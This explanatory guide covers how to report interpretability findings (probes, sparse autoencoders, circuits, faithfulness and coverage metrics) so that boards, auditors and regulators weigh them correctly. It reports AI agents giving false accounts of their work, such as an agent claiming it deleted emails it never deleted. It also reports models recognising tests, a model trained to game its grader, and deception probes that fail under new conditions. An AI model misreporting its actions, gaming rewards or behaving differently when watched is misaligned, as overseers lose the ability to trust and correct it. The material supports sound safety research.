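# How to report interpretability findings so that readers give them the right weight

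## What is an interpretability finding, and who has to judge it?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by studying what happens inside it. A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Engineers design the training, but they don't write the resulting computation by hand, and nobody can understand it just by looking at the numbers. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn some of those numbers into statements such as "these components copy a name from earlier in the text".

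An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside a model, based at least partly on its activations or its weights (the values that training sets). Behavioural evidence is a record of what the model did in tests or in use. Both now appear in documents in which AI developers argue that a model is safe enough, including system cards, which describe a model's tests and safety results, and risk reports, which argue how much risk a developer's models pose. Many of the people who act on these documents cannot rerun the analysis, so they rely heavily on how its authors word it.

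### The kinds of finding that reach safety documents

The simplest kind of finding is a probe's score. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using labeled examples, to detect a concept or state. They then use it to score new examples. The usual summary of those scores is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in the reports that AI agents write for their users, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. The transcripts came from Google's Gemini models, but the researchers obtained the activations by replaying the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model. The score therefore shows what the probe could detect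 from GLM-4.7-Flash's activations, not from Gemini's.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. A person or, often, another language model then inspects the texts on which a feature is active and names it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's internal analyses of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features named "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". An SAE finding is a claim that a feature was active or inactive while the model did something. The feature's name is a hypothesis, and an alarming name can influence readers more than the evidence for it does.

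A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. They support the claim by ablation, which means removing a component's activity, or replacing it with a reference value, and seeing how the output changes. In a standard example, a model that has picked up the repeating pattern in the sequence A B C A B predicts C next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes how a small two-layer model does this with two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a text. One head writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position holding C also records that B preceded it. When the model reaches the second B, the other head uses that information to locate C and makes it more likely as the next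 token. Ablating heads of this second kind damages the small model's ability to learn from its context. In larger models the mechanism is more complex.

An attribution graph traces which features influenced which others as the model produced one particular output. Researchers typically build it by replacing parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, then calculating the strength of each link. In a hypothetical case from the same survey, someone tricks a model into writing bomb instructions, and the graph shows features for explosives activating features for potassium nitrate, which then influence the next word. Each graph describes a single prompt, and it may show only part of what the model computed because the substitute only approximates the original network.

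Natural-language descriptions are the easiest findings to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses two additional copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in text, the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone, and training rewards texts that allow accurate reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the texts named "rabbit" as the planned rhyme ahead of time. The descriptions can also be false. One included a phrase supposedly from the context, "Wearing my white jacket", that did not appear there. A reader can catch that error by checking the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and tries to corroborate them with other methods.

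### Behavioural evidence

None of this is needed to show that a model misleads people. Zhang and colleagues also ran nine models through 477 variants of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, each with added pressure, for example a notice from an apparent authority. A language-model judge then compared each agent's report with the log of what the agent had done. Among the runs with a verdict, the judge found deception in none of 472 for Claude Opus 5 and in 114 of 459 (about 25%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had used up its query quota and deleted nothing, yet reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails. System cards contain many results of this sort. For instance, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers use hidden instructions to try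 to hijack an agent.

Behavioural evidence is direct, and a layperson can follow it. But it covers only the situations someone tried, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic's natural-language descriptions of a model's internal activity showed signs of such recognition 16% of the time, although the model's output never mentioned it. The figure was 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. These percentages are a strong reason to look inside models, but they are themselves interpretability findings, and they are uncertain because the method sometimes produces fabricated details.

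### What a calibrated report is

A calibrated report leaves readers as confident in a claim as the evidence warrants. If a developer hedges a useful warning signal so heavily that its board ignores it, the report has failed, just as it would have by overselling the signal.

Reporting a finding accurately is largely a matter of choosing verbs that the method supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need. If certain activations occur alongside refusals, that supports a claim of association. If changing those activations changes refusals, that supports a claim about the effect of that change under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that a component is the only mechanism, or that the model would have refused a specific prompt if a single activation had been different.

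| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not establish alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate probe | The concept is decodable from this layer | The model represents or uses the concept here |
| SAE with low reconstruction error | A few features at a time reproduce the activations well | These features are the one true set of the model's concepts |
| Feature name that holds up on new text | The name predicts when the feature is active | The feature plays the role its name suggests |
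| Ablated circuit | Removing these parts changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | This is *the* mechanism of the behaviour |

Interpretability papers often appear to use wording that could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found such wording in 53.5% of 185 scored claims. The rate was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain it. The figure is a rough estimate, because language models did most of the annotation and agreed only moderately about how strong a given wording was, and the coding rules counted a hedged claim at full strength. Setting aside conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. They measured the risk that someone who skims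 an abstract, or a policy-maker who cites it, will believe more than the evidence supports.

### How a true finding can mislead

Careful verbs do not solve everything, because a finding can be correct, and correctly worded, and still leave a false impression.

A search that finds nothing may have covered only a small part of the model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit. The statement is true, but the circuit may be in the other 70%. They recommend that the team name the region it searched, for example the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, and avoid any wording that implies no such circuit exists.

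A probe can also excel on one test and fail on the next, and a board that hears only the first score won't know about the failure. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model to separate answers given under an instruction to be honest from answers given under an instruction to lie. Every probe scored an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then applied the same probes, without retraining, to statements that contradicted the model's own estimated belief. The scores fell to between 0.147 and 0.753. Three of the four were below 0.25, so those three probes mostly ranked honest statements as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. In 29–41% of the original "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. In the two model sizes that Kumar checked, the probe did equally well on those examples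 and on real lies, so it may have been detecting the instruction. Some of the fragility can be repaired. Unfamiliar writing styles reduced the largest model's probe to chance, but adding four styles to its training data restored an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others.

Small samples are harder to notice, since a score with three decimals looks precise. *AgentDecept* reports an AUROC of 0.979, based on 37 deceptive runs. With the alarm threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns trigger it, the probe caught 21 of those runs (56.8%). At 1%, it caught seven (18.9%). A developer could truthfully report the AUROC or either detection rate, and each would give readers a very different idea of how well the probe works. The false alarm rate also applies to single turns, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be considerably higher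 than 2%.

Finally, researchers may have picked the finding from many. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often present carefully selected examples, samples from a narrow range of inputs, or capabilities on which the method does well, and may omit negative results, failure cases and coverage statistics. They add that many papers skip comparison with simple alternatives, and that the field rewards explanations more for being persuasive than for being faithful to the model. They base this judgement on a survey of the literature, not a count, so it doesn't show how often selection distorts a result. Readers can't detect selection from the finished paper, because three striking features look the same on the page whether the team examined three or three thousand.

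### Three readers and their decisions

Different readers use the same finding to make different decisions. A company's board decides whether to approve or delay a release. It has limited time and has to weigh internal findings against everything else it knows about the model, so it mainly needs to know whether a finding should affect its decision at all. An auditor tests claims, so a conclusion is of little use without the data, the thresholds, the failed attempts and enough access to repeat the work. A regulator checks whether the developer did what the law or its own published commitments require, so it needs statements specific enough to check and similar enough to compare across companies.

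In practice, one document can combine these roles. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was below its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. It also reported that tests by METR, an outside evaluator, were consistent with its own low estimate of risk from automated AI research.

### An invented case

The following developer and its statement are fictional. Shortly before a release, the developer tells its board:

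> "We identified the circuit behind the model's honest answers, and our deception probe and feature search found nothing worrying."

Suppose that nobody is lying and that the team did competent work. A board member would probably come away reassured. These questions remain open:

1. How much of the model's honest behaviour does the circuit account for, and on which prompts?
2. What happened when the team ablated the circuit, and does the result justify "the circuit behind" and not merely "a circuit involved in"? *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that a good faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, cannot replace a statement of the assumptions behind a causal claim.
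3. How uncertain are the results? On how many known cases of deception did the team test the probe, and would a different dataset have given a different answer?
4. What does "nothing worrying" mean? The probe and the search might have missed deception that was there, and the team might have tried other methods that failed.
5. Did the team write down what would count as worrying before it looked?
6. How did the model behave in tests, and does that agree with the internal findings?
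7. Is this sentence better or worse than what boards, auditors and regulators receive today?
8. Which of the missing facts belong in a standard one-page summary?
9. If the board had that page, would it judge the model any better?

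## How much of the model's behaviour does an explanation cover?

The invented developer told its board that it had identified "the circuit behind the model's honest answers". A board member can't weigh that claim without knowing how much of the honest behaviour the circuit accounts for. Researchers call this share coverage. They measure it in at least four ways, and a developer could report any of them to a board as "we explained 90% of it".

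| What someone may call "explained" | Question it answers | What a high figure leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the activations reconstructed | How closely does the explanation reproduce the model's internal numbers? | Whether a person can understand the explanation, and whether the missing part affects the output |
| Loss recovered | How well does the model still predict text when it runs on the reconstruction? | Which abilities the reconstruction damaged |
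| Share of prompts with a usable account | How often does the method tell researchers something informative? | How complete each account is |
| Share of a concept's occurrences on which its feature is active (recall) | How reliably does the feature respond to the concept? | How often the feature is active without the concept |

Variance explained can rise even as an explanation becomes unreadable. It compares the error in reconstructing activations with the error from always guessing the average activation, so guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use it to score paired model copies that turn activations into text and back. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while variance explained kept rising. The team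 fixed this by first training both copies on readable summaries.

### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

A language model's loss is its average surprise at the next token (a word or piece of a word) in real text, so lower is better. To test an SAE, researchers run the model, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and see how much the loss rises. The rise is hard to interpret by itself, so they usually compare it with the damage from a much cruder replacement, the baseline:

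> loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with reconstruction) / (baseline loss − original loss)

Suppose the invented developer's model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction. If the baseline loss is 12, the SAE recovers (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0) = 98%. If the baseline loss is 4, it recovers (4 − 2.2) / (4 − 2.0) = 90%. The SAE and the model are the same in both cases, so the unexplained share grows from 2% to 10% only because the second baseline has a lower loss.

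A baseline loss of 12 is worse than that of a model guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which would be about 10.8. Researchers can easily get a very high baseline by setting all the activations at a layer to zero, because the rest of the network never encountered this in training. Replacing each activation with its average value usually does less damage, so it is a stricter test. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results against both baselines for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model. The smallest SAE recovers 91.5% of the loss against the zero baseline and 87.6% against the average. For one of the paper's SAEs on Google's larger Gemma 2 2B, the figures are 98.3% and 98.0%, so the choice doesn't always matter much. Readers can't tell which situation applies unless the report names the baseline, and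 it's easy to print all three losses.

### Translating lost performance into training compute

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, suggests a different measure, based on training compute. The researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from one layer of GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on the SAE's reconstruction of those activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline, but the researchers put this figure in a footnote because they thought even very poor explanations could score well on that measure.

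Both figures describe the same SAE. They are so far apart because loss falls slowly as developers add compute, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the invented developer's loss by 11%. The developer would then get a loss of 2.2 from a model trained with about 15% of the original compute. The developer could therefore truthfully report 98%, 90% or 15% to the board.

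The 10% figure expresses the loss in terms of compute, which developers can interpret because they know what a model with a tenth of the compute is like. It does not mean that the SAE explained a tenth of GPT-4. Two models with equal loss may also have different abilities, and the conversion requires a curve of loss against compute, which an outside auditor may not have. The result is more than two years old, so it doesn't show how good current SAEs are, but the arithmetic still applies to any report that gives only a percentage of loss recovered.

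Neither figure measures how much a person understands, because an SAE can reproduce activations well with features that nobody can explain. Gao and colleagues generated simple text patterns to predict when each feature would be active, then checked the predictions. One pattern was right 97% of the time when it predicted activity, but caught only 56% of the real cases. Another was right 6% of the time and caught 5%. They then ran GPT-2 Small on feature activity predicted from such patterns alone. This explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens would. That is a weak baseline, but the patterns were also a kind of explanation chosen because it takes little compute.

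### What Anthropic disclosed about circuit tracing

Loss recovered describes average performance over a large body of text, but an attribution graph describes a single output, so it needs other coverage measures. Anthropic published two papers on these graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

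Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify, that the examples they published are successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is the share of prompts, chosen by the researchers, on which they judged the method successful, so it would be wrong to cite it as "Anthropic can explain 25% of Claude's behaviour".

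In these graphs, the readable substitute replaces the model's MLP layers, which process information at each position in a text. The researchers call the resulting model the replacement model. In a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To filter out uninteresting tokens, the researchers had kept only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The 50% figure doesn't carry over to Haiku, where the substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% in the small model.

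When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add back whatever the substitute model got wrong, and these corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. Error nodes affect other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. Including them makes the output match the original model's exactly, so an exact match doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. That depends on how much of the influence on the output comes through readable features.

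Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much an explanation covers. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error nodes, so it gives partial credit for nodes that are only partly explained. The replacement score counts only the influence that travels all the way from the prompt to the output through features. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph of the same prompt made with a simpler type of substitute scored 0.78 and 0.37. Reporting only completeness would make the two graphs look almost equally good.

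Researchers lose more coverage when they make the graph small enough to read. For a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting cut it to 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter setting cut it to 27 nodes and 0.58. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a simple diagram of the steps that interest them. Most readers will remember this diagram, but the researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour it accounts for, since it often omits parts that are necessary but dull.

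Some gaps don't affect these scores. The method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine where in the text the model fetches information from. In one test, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, and 1945 was option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

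### What later tools disclose

Some later tools continue parts of this practice. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the effects of error nodes as well as features, so its users can see how much of a graph is unexplained. A LessWrong post on *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* states that its evidence comes from short factual prompts on one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and that its method does not model how attention routes information. A written statement of scope like this is less precise than a score, but a non-specialist can use it immediately.

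Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the variance explained by natural language autoencoders starts at around 0.3–0.4 and reaches 0.6–0.8 by the end of training. As this figure rises, the descriptions become more informative, but the rate of false claims about the text the model was reading stays roughly flat. Higher variance explained also doesn't reliably indicate better descriptions when comparing models. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had lower variance explained than those for two smaller Claude models, yet did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained the right information.

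Variance explained doesn't measure how much of the model and the text researchers examined. An autoencoder that describes activations in text reads a single layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether a concept shows up. It writes about 500 tokens per activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, and researchers have to pick sections. A useful coverage statement for this method would therefore include the layer and the share of tokens examined.

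### Missing features

A method that describes a model with a dictionary of features can only report concepts that are in the dictionary. Leask and colleagues tested how much a dictionary leaves out by adding features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

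Features that pointed in a clearly different direction from everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve it, so the researchers used similarity of direction as a shortcut for sorting features. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. Lin and Liu (2026) give the share as about one-third. The share depends on which SAEs are compared and on the cut-off for a close match, so anyone quoting it should state both. Chance differences between training runs explain only a little of the mismatch, because 94% of features had a close match when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size.

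One of the missing features was active on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher. Loss recovered barely reflects such gaps. Against the zero baseline, the smaller SAE scores 91.5% and the larger one 94.2%, even though the SAEs differ by hundreds of features.

Training a bigger SAE helps, but does not produce a complete list of the model's concepts. Leask and colleagues found that features in large SAEs are often combinations of simpler ones. For instance, they could break down a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

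Missing features also make it hard to interpret a partial success. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether Haiku did not plan ahead or planned with concepts that the dictionary lacked.

### Absorbed features

A feature that is in the dictionary and has a sensible name can also fail to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. One SAE had a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could correctly identify the word's first letter.

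This happens because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with as few active features as possible. The straightforward way to represent "short" uses two features, one for the word and one for "starts with S". But "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into the feature for "short" and leave the general feature off. The reconstruction is just as accurate and uses one feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They reproduced it in a toy system with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one.

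They then checked that the model was using the absorbed information. Ablating the "short" feature impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not get rid of it. Absorption remains a concern. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes SAEs with a hierarchy of features, still uses the first-letter task to count how often the main features for a letter fail to detect that letter.

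A gap in a spelling feature is harmless, but a feature named "deception" could have the same kind of gap. It might be active on most lies but inactive on false claims about having finished a task, because a more specific feature has absorbed those. The team would never find this gap by looking only at texts on which the feature is active. They have to start from labelled examples of as many kinds of deception as possible and report the share on which the feature is active, and also how often it is active on honest text.

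### Is a small fraction enough for safety?

A developer could object that most of what a model computes has nothing to do with safety. Nobody needs to know how a model handles commas to find out whether it is lying, so 5% coverage might be enough if it includes the computation that matters for safety.

Some claims don't depend on how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", its graph includes features for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that an internal "Texas" step influenced the answer, and it would be just as good if nothing else about the model were understood. Similarly, showing that a specific feature makes a model lie is an important finding, however little of the model's behaviour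 it explains.

The objection fails when a developer uses a partial explanation as reassurance, because the rest may also contain the part that matters. There is some reason to expect dangerous behaviour to be over-represented there, because averages hide rare events. Suppose the invented developer's model has a dishonest behaviour that affects one token in 10,000, and the SAE misses the mechanism so badly that the loss on those tokens rises by 5. The average loss rises only from 2.2 to 2.2005, and loss recovered falls only from 98% to 97.995%.

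Coverage can also be worst on strange inputs, which are what attackers use. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find out why Haiku refused a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. In another test, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its own grading system. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and these cases show how that could happen.

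A developer that wants to rely on a small fraction has to show that it is the right one. The invented developer would need to measure coverage on the behaviour it made a claim about, because a figure of 98% on general text doesn't measure that. It would test how much of the model's honesty remains when the model runs on the explanation alone, and on what share of known lies, including unusual ones, the relevant features are active.

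## What do faithfulness and ablation results show?

Researchers measure how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for by disabling the rest of the model and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. They usually report the result as a percentage called faithfulness. This percentage depends heavily on how they disable the rest, and even when it is very high, the model may have other ways to produce the same behaviour.

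### An ablation test, step by step

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 Small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested it roughly as follows:

1. They chose a task, which was to complete sentences about two people with the right name. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop together, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right name is "Mary".
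2. They chose a metric. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The full model averaged 3.56 on this logit difference and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.
3. They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.
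4. They replaced the activity of attention heads outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. Such an average keeps what the sentences have in common, including their grammar, but erases which name appears twice.
5. They compared the scores. The circuit alone scored 0.46 lower than the full model, so it achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

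Summarising this as "26 heads explain 87% of the behaviour" would leave out that the researchers left all of the model's MLP layers in place when they tested the circuit. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Calculating faithfulness

Dividing the circuit's score by the full model's score makes sense only if a model with nothing left intact would score zero, and often it doesn't. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore use a formula that subtracts the score of the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated:

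> faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

Suppose the invented developer's honesty circuit has 40 attention heads. The team tests it on 400 prompts in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The metric is the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the suggested one, and the full model scores 4.0.

The team first replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations. The circuit alone scores 3.5 and the empty circuit scores 0, so faithfulness is (3.5 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 87.5%. The team then repeats the test with activations from a matched prompt, which has a different question but the same suggested answer. The circuit scores only 2.0, and the empty circuit scores −0.5 because it has no information about the original question and slightly favours the user's suggestion. Faithfulness is now (2.0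 + 0.5) / (4.0 + 0.5) = 56%. As with loss recovered, the developer could truthfully report either figure.

Faithfulness can also exceed 100%. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name, and a circuit that omits such heads can favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. If the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, a score of 120% is as far off as 80%.

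### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. To test whether the circuit is necessary, researchers ablate it, leave everything else intact, and measure how much the behaviour degrades. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

A circuit that is sufficient for a task may not be necessary for it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. Each would get a perfect faithfulness score, but removing only one wouldn't affect the model's performance. Similarly, when they ablated the heads in GPT-2 Small that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

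The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then checked whether anything else was missing by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by about the same amount. They did when the researchers picked heads at random. But a deliberate search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two scores up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's score. The circuit was still missing something important, which measuring faithfulness had not revealed. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the more complete circuit did.

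More recent studies show that the two tests can disagree in either direction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both for 16 prompts in the style of simple stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits were at least 95% faithful, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold for only 11. For some prompts, the word kept much of its probability after ablation, which suggests that the model had other ways to predict it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how four models handle the difference between living and non-living things, reports the opposite pattern. Circuits often had to be large to reproduce the behaviour, yet ablating just the 20 most important connections pushed faithfulness below 10%. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains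 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

Circuit size matters because the whole model is 100% faithful to itself, so high faithfulness is trivial to reach without a limit on size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six known circuits for unnecessary connections. They could remove about 20% of the connections in Wang and colleagues' circuit with little loss of faithfulness. They could remove about half from a circuit that completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Only two of the six circuits passed all the strict tests, and both were circuits that researchers had deliberately built into a model.

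### Comparison with random components

Removing almost any large part of a network does some damage, so a drop in performance after ablation means little by itself. The usual control is to ablate random components of the same number and type. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this into their measure of necessity:

> necessity = (accuracy after ablating random components − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

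Suppose a model's accuracy is 90%, and removing the circuit lowers it to 30%, while removing a random set of components lowers it to 75%. Necessity is then (75 − 30) / 90 = 50%.

Known circuits generally do better than random ones. Shi and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the predicted word almost unchanged.

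But a circuit can pass this control without being very specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, ablated each circuit, and measured accuracy on its own task and on the others. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method for finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which apparently matter for almost everything the models do. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific.

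The hypothetical developer should therefore run both controls. Suppose ablating the 40 heads it identified lowers the model's preference for the true answer from 4.0 to 1.0, while ablating 40 random heads lowers it only to 3.8. Even with this large difference, if ablating the heads the model uses for arithmetic also lowered the preference to about 1.0, the developer would probably have found heads the model needs to answer any question, honestly or not.

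### How the method changes the score

The two results for the fictional circuit, 87.5% and 56%, are less far apart than some real ones. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that together define an ablation test:

| Choice | Some of the options |
| --- | --- |
| Level of detail | Attention heads and MLP layers, neurons, or sparse features |
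| What to replace | A component's whole output, one connection, or a full path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or activations from another prompt |
| Positions in the text | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices about how to test a circuit. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had a published faithfulness score of 87%, and found that other reasonable choices could produce scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, which matches the original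 hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100%.

The faithfulness percentage also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores 1 on one prompt and 7 on another, and the circuit scores 2 and 4. Averaging the scores first gives 3 / 4 = 75%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 57%, which average to 129%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they calculated the percentages first. Miller and colleagues also found that the score varied greatly between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on many individual prompts.

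Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they demonstrate this with a tiny model whose algorithm they knew exactly. One of its connections carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, which suggests it belongs in the circuit, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, which suggests it doesn't. Both results are correct because the two ablations test different things. If the invented developer sets activations to zero, it tests everything the model needs to answer a question at all, including grammar. If it uses matched prompts instead, it tests something closer to how the model picks the true answer over the suggested one. The developer should use the test that fits its claim, and also publish the other result if it differs a lot.

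The problem has persisted since 2024. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a simple copying task. They scored each circuit once with only its selected connections and once, as is more common, with every outgoing connection from its components. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it included many connections outside the claimed circuit.

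### How the MIB benchmark makes scores comparable

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) removes much of this freedom. Mueller and colleagues fixed the tasks, the metric and the matched prompt that supplies the replacement values for each test example. The tasks are the name-completion task, two-digit arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set.

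*MIB* compares methods for finding circuits. It tests each method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, so that no method is scored only at a convenient size. It then plots faithfulness against size and calculates two scores. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards methods for finding components that help the model do the task. The second is the area between the curve and 100%, where 0 is best. This score penalises circuits for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse, which makes it more relevant to safety, where the aim is to find out what the model actually does.

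On name completion in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75 and several methods scored 0.02 or 0.03 (lower is better). On the harder science questions, with Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best method scored 0.18. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether methods found the right connections without relying on faithfulness. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.44 for random scores.

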